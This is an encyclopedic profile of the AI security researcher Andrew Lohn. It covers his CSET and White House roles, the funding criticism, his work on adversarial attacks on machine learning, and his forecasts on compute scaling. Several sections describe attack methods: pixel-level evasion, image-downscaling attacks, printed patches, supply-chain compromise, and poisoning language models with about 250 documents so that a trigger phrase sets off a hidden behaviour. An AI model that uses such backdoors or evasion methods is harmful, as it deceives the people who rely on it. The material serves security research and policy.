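# Andrew Lohn's research on AI security, computing limits and cyber conflict, and his White House service

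## Lohn's career, his role at CSET and his time at the National Security Council

Andrew Lohn is an engineer and policy researcher who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and computer security. He is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, and leads its CyberAI Project. In 2023 and 2024 he worked at the White House on the National Security Council (NSC) staff.

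In most of his research at CSET, he studies how people can attack machine learning systems (software that learns its behavior from data), how long growth in computing power can keep driving AI progress, or whether AI does more for attackers or defenders of computer networks. CSET also lists publications by him on disinformation and deepfakes, some written with his colleague Josh Goldstein.

### Models, training and compute

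In this field, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as the label "truck". The function contains parameters, numbers that determine how it treats the input. Engineers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats the process with the next example.

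Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a single parameter w, which starts at 2, and a training example pairs the input 3 with the right answer 9. The model outputs 6, so the squared error, (wx − 9)², is 9, and its slope with respect to w is 2x(wx − 9), or −18. Training subtracts a small fraction of that slope from w. If the fraction is one hundredth, w rises to 2.18 and the output to 6.54. After many repetitions, w settles close to 3. Large models are trained the same way, with billions of parameters adjusted at once. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

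Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every word or word fragment in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, operations. Researchers often count in petaFLOPS-days instead. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion per second, about 8.64 × 10^19, and GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them. In *Securing the Digital Commons*, Lohn (2022) told Congress that the computing for powerful models often costs thousands to millions of dollars, not including paying for the expertise to design them.

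### From nanotechnology to AI policy

Lohn earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at McMaster University in Canada and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He then worked in materials science and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA, Hewlett Packard Labs and a few startups. He was next an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, where he led research mainly on cybersecurity and AI before moving to CSET.

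The most recent detailed account of Lohn's posts is a biography from April 2026, when he testified on Chinese acquisition of American data and AI before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It lists him as leader of the CyberAI Project and adds a recent period as a visiting scientist at MIT FutureTech, where he studied the economic and technical requirements of AI.

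That project is almost as old as CSET. CSET (2019) announced it in November 2019, with a $2 million grant from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Georgetown professor Ben Buchanan in charge. Work started in January 2020, and the foundation later added $3 million, for a total of $5 million over five years. John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, directed the project after Buchanan, and an undated CSET page, *CyberAI Project*, still lists him as director. The page also lists six research topics: automation of cyber operations, the security of AI systems, disinformation, the workforce, compute, and the progress of other countries. Lohn's three questions fall under automation, AI security and compute.

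### CSET and its funding

CSET opened in early 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Its staff study what new technologies mean for national and international security. They build datasets, translate foreign documents on AI, brief officials and testify to Congress. Their stated aim, in CSET's *Who We Are*, is to "serve as trusted advisors to national security policymakers".

Most of CSET's money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It granted CSET $55 million before the launch and another $42 million in 2021, Brendan Bordelon reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). CSET put its total funding from all donors at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. CSET's *Funding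 Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. The Hewlett Foundation, Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among the donors in the next band, which starts at $1 million. Several companies with a direct stake in AI policy have given much less: Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI between $15,000 and $199,999 each, and the chipmaker Nvidia under $15,000.

Under its stated policies, CSET does not lobby, bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas, and requires employees to disclose outside interests. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, was previously a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, CSET's main donor.

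### Three hearings in 2022

By the spring of 2022, Lohn had published reports on attacks against machine learning and on limits to growth in compute, and congressional committees began calling him as a witness. He testified three times in just over seven weeks.

- May 3, 2022: the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity of the Senate Armed Services Committee, at a hearing on AI applications to operations in cyberspace. Lohn covered AI in cyber defense, AI in cyber offense, and the weaknesses of AI systems themselves.
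- May 11, 2022: two subcommittees of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee sitting together, Investigations and Oversight, and Research and Technology. The hearing was about open-source software, and Lohn spoke about the datasets, models and code that AI developers share.
- June 22, 2022: the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection, and Innovation of the House Homeland Security Committee. The record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Securing the Future* (2022), shows him on a panel with witnesses from IBM, Mastercard and a technology trade association.

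At the first of these, Lohn told the senators he spoke from "an external vantage point" (Lohn, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*). CSET uses no classified sources, he had no access to private corporate data, and there were surely capabilities and incidents he did not know about. The next year he joined the NSC staff.

### At the National Security Council

Lohn was Director for Emerging Technology at the National Security Council. CSET's profile calls him "the Director", while the commission's biography calls him "a Director". The biography dates his service to 2023 and 2024 but doesn't give the months.

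The NSC is the president's forum for national security policy, and its staff work in the Executive Office of the President. A director there is a mid-level official, below the senior directors who run whole offices. For example, Ivan Kanapathy, NSC director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia from 2018, advised the president and the national security advisor and led efforts to get government agencies to develop and carry out a common policy, according to his Federalist Society biography. A director for technology would do this kind of coordination on a subject that involves the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and others.

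Lohn did not have to leave CSET to take the post. CSET, in its profile of him and in a press release (CSET, 2026), attributes this to an "Interdepartmental Personnel Act agreement". The law's correct name is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and it covers exchanges between the federal government and outside bodies such as states, tribal governments and universities.

The rules are in *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Before an assignment starts, the employee, the federal agency and the university sign a written agreement that records their obligations to one another. The assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. Either the agency or the university can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the university no longer employs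 the person.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, lists further conditions on its guidance page *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The employee must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days, and the agreement should guarantee a return to the old job or a comparable one. The two institutions negotiate how to split the salary and benefits. The agency may pay all, some or none of them, and the side that gains more from the assignment should generally pay more. The visitor can lead projects and assign work but cannot write a federal employee's annual performance rating. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout the assignment and forbids, among other things, taking part in a matter in which the visitor's home institution has a financial interest.

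### What the White House decided in 2023

Between July and September of that year, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on the safety and security of their AI models, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In October, the Commerce Department tightened the limits it had set a year earlier on exports of advanced chips to China.

On October 30 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, summarizes its aims as safer AI systems, more innovation, protection of privacy and civil rights, and responsible use of AI by the government. The order gave agencies more than 100 tasks. One was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help write safety guidelines within 270 days. Another required developers to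 report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or about 1.2 million petaFLOPS-days, which made compute part of federal policy. The order also defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, including escape from human control through deception. In an annotated edition from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre considered those dangers "somewhat speculative" at the time.

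The order called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued in October 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the memorandum's main purpose was to give federal agencies clear policy and specific tasks on the most advanced AI.

Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May 2025 his administration also withdrew a chip export rule, though this was a worldwide rule from January 2025, after Lohn's time at the NSC. The council's own role in the subject has shrunk as well. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from the newsletter Horizon Launchpad, describes the council as formerly central to work on emerging technology and notes that a more recent executive order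 on AI assigns it no role.

The public record does not show what part Lohn had in any of these decisions. His biography gives no months for his service, so it does not establish whether he had joined the staff when Biden signed the order.

### Colleagues in government, and the criticism

Several of Lohn's CSET colleagues had taken jobs at the White House before him. In 2021, Jason Matheny, the founding director, became deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the NSC's coordinator for technology. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security. Buchanan, the first head of the CyberAI Project, was an NSC director for technology and national security before he became the White House special advisor for AI in 2023.

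Critics have objected to the money behind such moves. Bordelon's article focused on a separate program, the Horizon fellowships, through which Open Philanthropy funded AI staff in Congress and federal agencies, but he placed CSET in the same network. He noted that Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told him that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, replied that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations.

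In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask which staff they had brought in under the personnel act to carry out Biden's order, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he argued that outside groups might be steering federal policy for their funders' benefit and cited a report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC and elsewhere.

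Buchanan's case is the best documented, and it only partly fits that charge. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Matheny had hired him from CSET under the act. The newspaper based this on records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than a donor. There is still a weaker worry that an official with a job waiting at a donor-funded center may lean toward the donor's views. Conflict-of-interest law does not address this, because it covers the financial interests of the home organization but not its donors' investments. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.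 He added that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them, which would produce the same pattern without anyone giving instructions.

The complaint about secrecy has better support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed how selected agencies used the program from 2016 to 2020. It saw advantages in the program but told Congress in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data on how often agencies used it. In Lohn's case, the public record shows that an agreement existed but not whether the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, as it did for Buchanan's.

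## How machine learning systems and their shared components can be attacked

Most hackers exploit mistakes in a program's code, but a machine learning system can fail under attack even if its code is correct, because its answers depend on parameters that training sets only approximately. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) argued that every model has such weaknesses, and that attackers can exploit them easily while defenders struggle to remove them.

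Security specialists sort the harm from an attack into loss of integrity, confidentiality or availability, and Lohn did the same. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong answers. An attack on confidentiality makes it leak information, and an attack on availability slows it down or stops it. Lohn said little about availability, the least popular of the three with attackers and researchers at the time. He described two attacks on integrity and three on confidentiality:

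- Evasion: the attacker alters the input to a finished model so that it makes a mistake.
- Data poisoning: the attacker alters training data so that a model learns a pattern the attacker wants. The pattern can stay dormant until a particular input, called a trigger, sets it off.
- Model extraction: the attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy.
- Membership inference: the attacker works out whether the training data included a particular person's record. Models tend to give more confident answers about examples from their training, and this can give the record away.
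- Model inversion: the attacker starts from an output, such as a name in a facial recognition system, and adjusts a random image until the model matches it to that name. The result approximates the person's face.

### The Healy Hall demonstration

To show how easy evasion is, Lohn ran a photograph of Healy Hall, a landmark on Georgetown's campus, through a common image classifier. The classifier labeled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence, which was reasonable because it had no label for universities. Lohn's program then changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see any difference, but the classifier labeled the new image "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The program had no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

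The attack ran so quickly because it involved no training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on a fixed set of examples, whereas evasion leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make a wrong answer more likely. Images are especially vulnerable because every pixel is an input, and tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001, but changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the total, moves it by 15.

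Lohn had an exact copy of the model he was attacking, which was a large advantage. He compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. An attacker without a copy could send the same doctored photograph to other classifiers, and many would probably mislabel it, but getting them to label it "triceratops" in particular would be much harder.

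### Why Lohn looked to the whole system for safety

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary bug by correcting a few lines of code and sending users a patch. The triceratops error cannot be fixed this way because no line of code is responsible for it. Lohn therefore compared these weaknesses to flaws in computer hardware, which are notoriously difficult to fix.

The defenses available in 2020 worked only against narrow kinds of attack. For example, a defense that stopped attackers who kept the average change per pixel small might not stop those who limited the largest change to any pixel. Retraining a model also cost more than finding a new way to attack it. Lohn saw better prospects for privacy. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what outsiders can learn about any one person in the training data, though it usually reduces the model's performance.

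Lohn concluded that designers should assume some components will fail and build the rest of the system to cope. A sticker on a stop sign might cause a self-driving car's vision model to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The error causes a crash only if the car then drives into a busy intersection. A car that also detects cross traffic by laser, registers that other cars are stopping, and has map data or rules about where stop signs usually stand can still brake. Security specialists call this approach defense in depth. Lohn acknowledged that it has limits, since an attacker may defeat several components or find one that all the others depend on.

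Rival countries' AI systems have the same weaknesses, and Lohn considered whether the United States should exploit them. Such attacks could make an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or reveal what data a rival had used. He leaned toward restraint. The United States is among the countries that stand to gain most from AI, so it would lose most if attacks on AI became normal. Restraint might also help the government recruit AI researchers. He thought countries could benefit from clear rules against attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure, even if their armed forces attacked each other's AI in a conflict.

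Lohn conceded that adversaries would make their own decisions about restraint. Enforcing a rule is also difficult, because a country must be able to tell when a rival has broken it. In an undated article on CSET's website, Neal Ziring, then technical director of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, called research on detecting these attacks "far less mature" than research on carrying them out.

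### Shared datasets, models and libraries

Developers usually build AI systems with shared datasets, pretrained models and code libraries, which together form the machine learning supply chain. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) examined how an attacker could use these resources to reach many systems at once, and Lohn raised the subject with Congress the following year. In March 2021, developers were downloading Google's machine learning library, TensorFlow, about 4 million times a month from the main distribution site for Python code.

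Attackers had already used this route against ordinary software. The developer who created Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer promptly changed the code to steal users' Bitcoin.

A contaminated dataset can corrupt the models trained on it. In the crudest case, someone relabels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets, which a careful reviewer might notice. Researchers have also left every label correct and made nearly invisible changes to pictures of frogs. A model trained on those pictures mistook planes for frogs.

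A poisoned pretrained model is even harder to detect. Researchers poisoned a language model so that rare letter combinations controlled whether it classified a review as positive or negative, and the effect could survive retraining on new data. Ordinary tests miss this because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Inspecting the training data may not help either, because the model's publisher may not release it or may release a clean dataset instead of the one it used.

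Machine learning systems inherit flaws from the libraries they use and from the libraries those depend on. TensorFlow's security page listed 6 vulnerabilities from 2018, 2 from 2019 and 34 from 2020. People may have found more in 2020 because they looked harder, not because the code got worse. TensorFlow also relies on NumPy, a library in which researchers found a flaw in 2019 rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

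Libraries could check that a downloaded dataset or model is the right file by comparing its hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the contents, but Lohn found that they generally did not. Those that did often used MD5, which had been broken for 15 years and lets an attacker make a clean file and a malicious one with the same hash. Even a sound hash shows only that a file is the one its publisher released, so it does not protect users if the publisher's own version is poisoned.

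Lohn recommended that the government help create a trusted repository of data, models and libraries that experts had checked. He wanted projects to keep inventories of their components, down to individual datasets and models. He also suggested that government security bodies, including U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, set up AI red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses. He advised against driving rival nations off American sharing sites such as GitHub, because they might build their own and gain control over what developers download.

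Two years later, progress was limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, published that April, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) judged that federal guidance on AI security was still vague and lacked concrete risks or countermeasures. There was also no standard way to track datasets and models and their vulnerabilities, which Lohn's inventories were meant to provide.

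### The image-resizing flaw

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, studied an easily fixed flaw in how the libraries shrink images, which other researchers had discovered in 2017. Image classifiers need pictures of a fixed size, so a library must first shrink any that are larger. Inception, a well-known classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. A common resizing method computes each pixel of the small image from just four pixels of the large one, so shrinking a 2,000 by 2,000 image for Inception uses at most 9% of its pixels. An attacker can hide a second picture in those pixels, so that people looking at the full image see a sloth while the classifier receives a shark.

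Lohn tested the flaw on 1,000 images, each with another picture hidden inside it. Inception's accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 86.9% to 0.2%, and it labeled the hidden ones correctly 86.6% of the time. He then turned on antialiasing, a setting that blends many neighboring pixels into each new one. Accuracy recovered to 82.1% on the visible pictures and fell to 0.3% on the hidden ones. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on untouched images by about two percentage points and made resizing large images slower.

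TensorFlow and OpenCV, another popular library, left antialiasing off by default. In 2023 Musser and colleagues reported that most machine learning libraries still used the less secure method by default. By then the fix had become harder to apply to existing systems, because a model trained on images resized one way needs substantial retraining to work well on images resized another way.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

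*Hacking AI* had warned that coding an attack is only one part of an operation. A team led by the RAND Corporation, with Lohn as a co-author, tested the physical part in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The team designed printed patterns, called patches, to confuse software that finds vehicles in aerial images.

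The patches worked well when the team pasted them into digital images. On a scale from 0 to 1, one detector's precision score fell from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. The team then printed patches up to four feet square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route in the California desert, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

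The team suspected that the printed patches failed because of changes in scale. In one digital test, shrinking an image to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel a patch's effect. The printing itself was probably not the cause, since the patches did confuse the detectors in close-up phone photographs. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat from such attacks "may be overstated". But they tested only one vehicle at one site. They also had limited resources and made only limited attempts to design patches that would survive changes of scale, so an attacker with more resources might do better.

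In another physical attack, in 2019, the Chinese company Tencent used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes toward oncoming traffic. Lohn also believes that criminals or spies have attacked AI systems without anyone reporting it. He bases this on conversations with engineers, which outsiders cannot check. In the CSET article, he said the engineers offer "more of a nod and a wink".

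By 2022 Lohn was describing the practical threat more cautiously. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) wrote in *Securing AI* that attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable and had caused less disruption in the real world than in the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool the detector from every angle, because one clear frame is enough to reveal the launcher.

The evidence on defenses supports Lohn's original pessimism. *Securing AI* describes a competition in which the winning defense reduced a classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62% and required extra training on more than a billion images, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) proposes a new defense against printed patches and reviews attacks going back to 2017, including 2023 patches against aerial detectors. New defenses keep appearing, which suggests that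 the problem remains open but does not show how much harder evasion has become.

### Reporting flaws, and the law

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the vendor privately so it can prepare a patch before they publish. Lohn and Hoffman argued that this practice suits machine learning poorly. A vendor may have no complete fix, or may find one too expensive. OpenAI noticed a bug in GPT-3 but chose not to spend an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. Some models also adapt to each user, so one person's copy may have a flaw that another's lacks.

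They therefore wanted researchers to inform users as well as vendors, because users must decide how much risk to accept. A phone owner, for instance, can turn off face unlocking. They also wanted researchers to supply working demonstrations of attacks more often. Security teams may have no other way to test their own version of a model, and because these attacks are unreliable, publishing them is less dangerous than publishing attacks on ordinary software.

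Musser and colleagues' report came out of a July 2022 workshop that CSET and Stanford held and Lohn helped organize. Participants preferred to adapt the existing systems for cataloging, scoring and disclosing software vulnerabilities. They thought these systems were broad enough to cover many AI flaws, and that the differences between AI flaws and other software vulnerabilities did not justify separate processes. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) raises more doubts about this approach. It points out that claims about a model's behavior have to meet a standard of statistical validity, and that many serious complaints about AI, such as bias, are not security vulnerabilities.

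The legal status of these attacks was also unclear. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly depends on whether someone gained access to a computer without authorization. An evasion attack may need no such access, since the attacker can submit a doctored image the same way a customer submits an ordinary one. Another part of the law forbids damage to a computer and defines damage broadly, so it might apply. The workshop's participants advised against a new law for the time being because they expected that other laws already covered most malicious attacks and worried that a ban on "AI hacking" would be too broad.

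### Poisoning large language models

Lohn wrote in 2020 that changing a single data point can sometimes poison a model. It was unclear whether this would matter for large language models, which train on far more text than anyone could check. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning impractical as datasets grew.

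Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the training text with 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

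For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 word fragments out of 260 billion. An earlier study had assumed attackers would control 0.1%, about 600 times as much. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger could make a model answer harmful requests, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

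The result from Souly and colleagues supports Lohn's warning about small changes, but only for simple behavior. Gibberish is easy to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the trigger would survive realistic safety training, but Souly and colleagues wrote that they had not tested this.

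Later training seems to weaken some kinds of data poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with planted public comments that favored one answer over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, comments making up 0.1% of the training data raised its preference for the planted answer from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of the effect remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

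Poisoning data and models can be cheap. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in about an hour for less than $100. *Poison in the Well* described this danger for pretrained models, though a real attacker would still have to persuade developers to use the poisoned model.

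A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Search summaries generally draw on web pages retrieved at the time of the query, so the claim may never have entered any model's training data.

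*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defenses against poisoning that remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or test the finished model for hidden triggers. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. In 2020, Lohn had judged that defenders appeared to be losing. Anthropic's argument is a reason to expect defenders to do better against poisoning, but only if developers look for it, and 250 documents are hard to find among 260 billion word fragments.

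## How long growth in computing power could continue

Retraining GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, and developers were already planning much larger models. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long the computing power used for the largest training runs could keep growing as fast as it had.

Lohn and Musser started from a trend that Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2018. Before 2012, the compute behind breakthrough models doubled about every two years, in line with improvements in computer chips. Then AlexNet, an image recognition system, made deep learning popular. From 2012 to 2018, the compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser called this the compute demand trendline.

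### What the trendline would cost

Lohn and Musser measured training in petaFLOPS-days, each of which would take an ordinary laptop about a year. They based their prices on the cost of renting Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A third-generation TPU running at its advertised top speed would take 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day, and renting it for that long cost about $450. At that price, training GPT-3, which took 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, would cost about $1.65 million. Other estimates for GPT-3 were higher because no real system runs at top speed all the time. Lohn and Musser deliberately kept their price low to avoid exaggerating how soon costs would become a problem.

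By the end of 2021, a training run on the trendline would need just over one million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million, which a government could afford. The cost of a run would match the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, by October 2022, the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and the entire gross domestic product of the United States by June 2026.

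Cheaper chips would barely change this. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months doubles about 3.5 times a year. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost still doubles about three times a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that this would postpone the date when the cost would reach GDP only to May 2027. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, which was closer to recent experience, the date would be November 2026. Prices had hardly fallen. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, offered 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Chips had become two to three times faster at training mainly by using less precise numbers, and there is a limit to how much precision a model can lose.

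### Chips, and the work of coordinating them

Even with enough money, developers could run out of chips to buy. From Nvidia's sales and market share, Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, which they thought was probably too high. They assumed that a chip lasts three years and performs 163 trillion operations per second, a speed that engineers had reached on A100s. Three years' supply of chips, running continuously for three years, would deliver about 19 billion petaFLOPS-days. The trendline reached that level in December 2025. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the date would be only a year later.

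Lohn and Musser also described an engineering problem that might matter sooner. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 chips, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split among eight chips. The chips have to pass results to one another constantly, and at large scale this traffic can jam. They considered this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. The chips would be 0.2% of the yearly supply and a large country could afford the cost, but it was uncertain whether anyone could make so many chips work together on one model.

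### The claim and the advice

Lohn and Musser concluded that this rate of growth could not last more than another two or three years, and that it might have ended already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline implied for its release date. They expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, and progress to depend more on better algorithms, better hardware and models designed for particular tasks. One example was AlphaFold, which transformed protein structure prediction after a few weeks of training on 16 TPUs.

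Lohn and Musser therefore advised the government to put talent ahead of spending on compute. They said it should pay for more education in AI and computer science, issue more visas to AI researchers, and make the country more attractive to immigrants. The National AI Research Resource, a planned federal program to support researchers, should teach people to write efficient algorithms and manage large systems, as well as give them computer time. They also wanted owners of the largest models to give vetted outside researchers access, as far as security allowed, so that a few rich institutions would not control the field.

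Others in Washington drew the opposite lesson. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated and possible to control.

### Asking the researchers

In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what held their work back. Lohn wrote the resulting report, *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), with four others. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money, and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also rejected projects over a lack of data more often than over a lack of compute. University and company researchers reported similar use of hardware and similar worries about it.

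According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, *The AI innovation race*, more than three quarters of respondents who gave a reason for revising a project cited problems getting enough compute. While 59% said compute had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, 40% expected it to contribute most over the next ten, as opinion shifted toward algorithms.

These answers are weak evidence about the largest models. CSET itself warned that researchers have an interest in saying that researchers matter. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, noted that the survey covered only researchers in the United States. It also took place months before ChatGPT appeared. Most respondents did not build general-purpose models, and those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough. The survey shows that compute was not the main constraint on AI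 research in general, but it does not show what limits a handful of leading companies. Outsiders cannot reanalyze the individual answers, because CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* provides the questionnaire and the analysis code but withholds the raw data to protect the respondents.

### Diminishing returns

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Lohn examined how much AI models would improve with more compute, rather than whether developers could keep adding it. OpenAI had tested models of different sizes on programming problems and found that their success followed a power law, in which performance depends on compute raised to a fixed exponent. Lohn converted this result into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. A $10 million model would solve a problem on 64% of attempts and a $100 million model on 74%. By extrapolation, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar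 model just over 91%. Each tenfold increase in spending removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

The record at the time was already 94.4%, set by developers who had adapted how GPT-4 worked on programming problems. Lohn calculated that reaching the same score by scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's curve came from only 23 problems of moderate difficulty, while the record was for the full set. GPT-4 scored 67% on the full set, below the 74% on the curve. The full set was therefore probably harder, and the real advantage of clever use is probably larger than it looks. The trillion-dollar figure is less reliable, since it extends the curve to 10,000 times the cost of the largest model on it.

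Larger models also cost more to run. Lohn derived a formula for the cost in dollars of producing a thousand tokens (words or word fragments):

cost of running ≈ 2.35 × 10^−5 × √(cost of training)

For a $100 million model, this gives about $0.24, twice what OpenAI charged. A model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. Lohn thought companies would respond by making models smaller than the formula assumed, and found that users of free models already preferred small ones. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, people downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest. He acknowledged that this sample may leave out the users who most need performance, because the best models were not on the site.

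Lohn completed *Scaling AI* before he started at the White House National Security Council, and the report cites data he retrieved on November 7, 2023. He therefore probably joined the council's staff after President Biden signed the executive order on AI on October 30. While preparing the report, he did paid work testing Meta's and OpenAI's language models for weaknesses.

### How the forecasts turned out

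Companies usually keep secret how much computing they use to train their models, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training took 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. These were the largest models for which it had estimates in May 2024.

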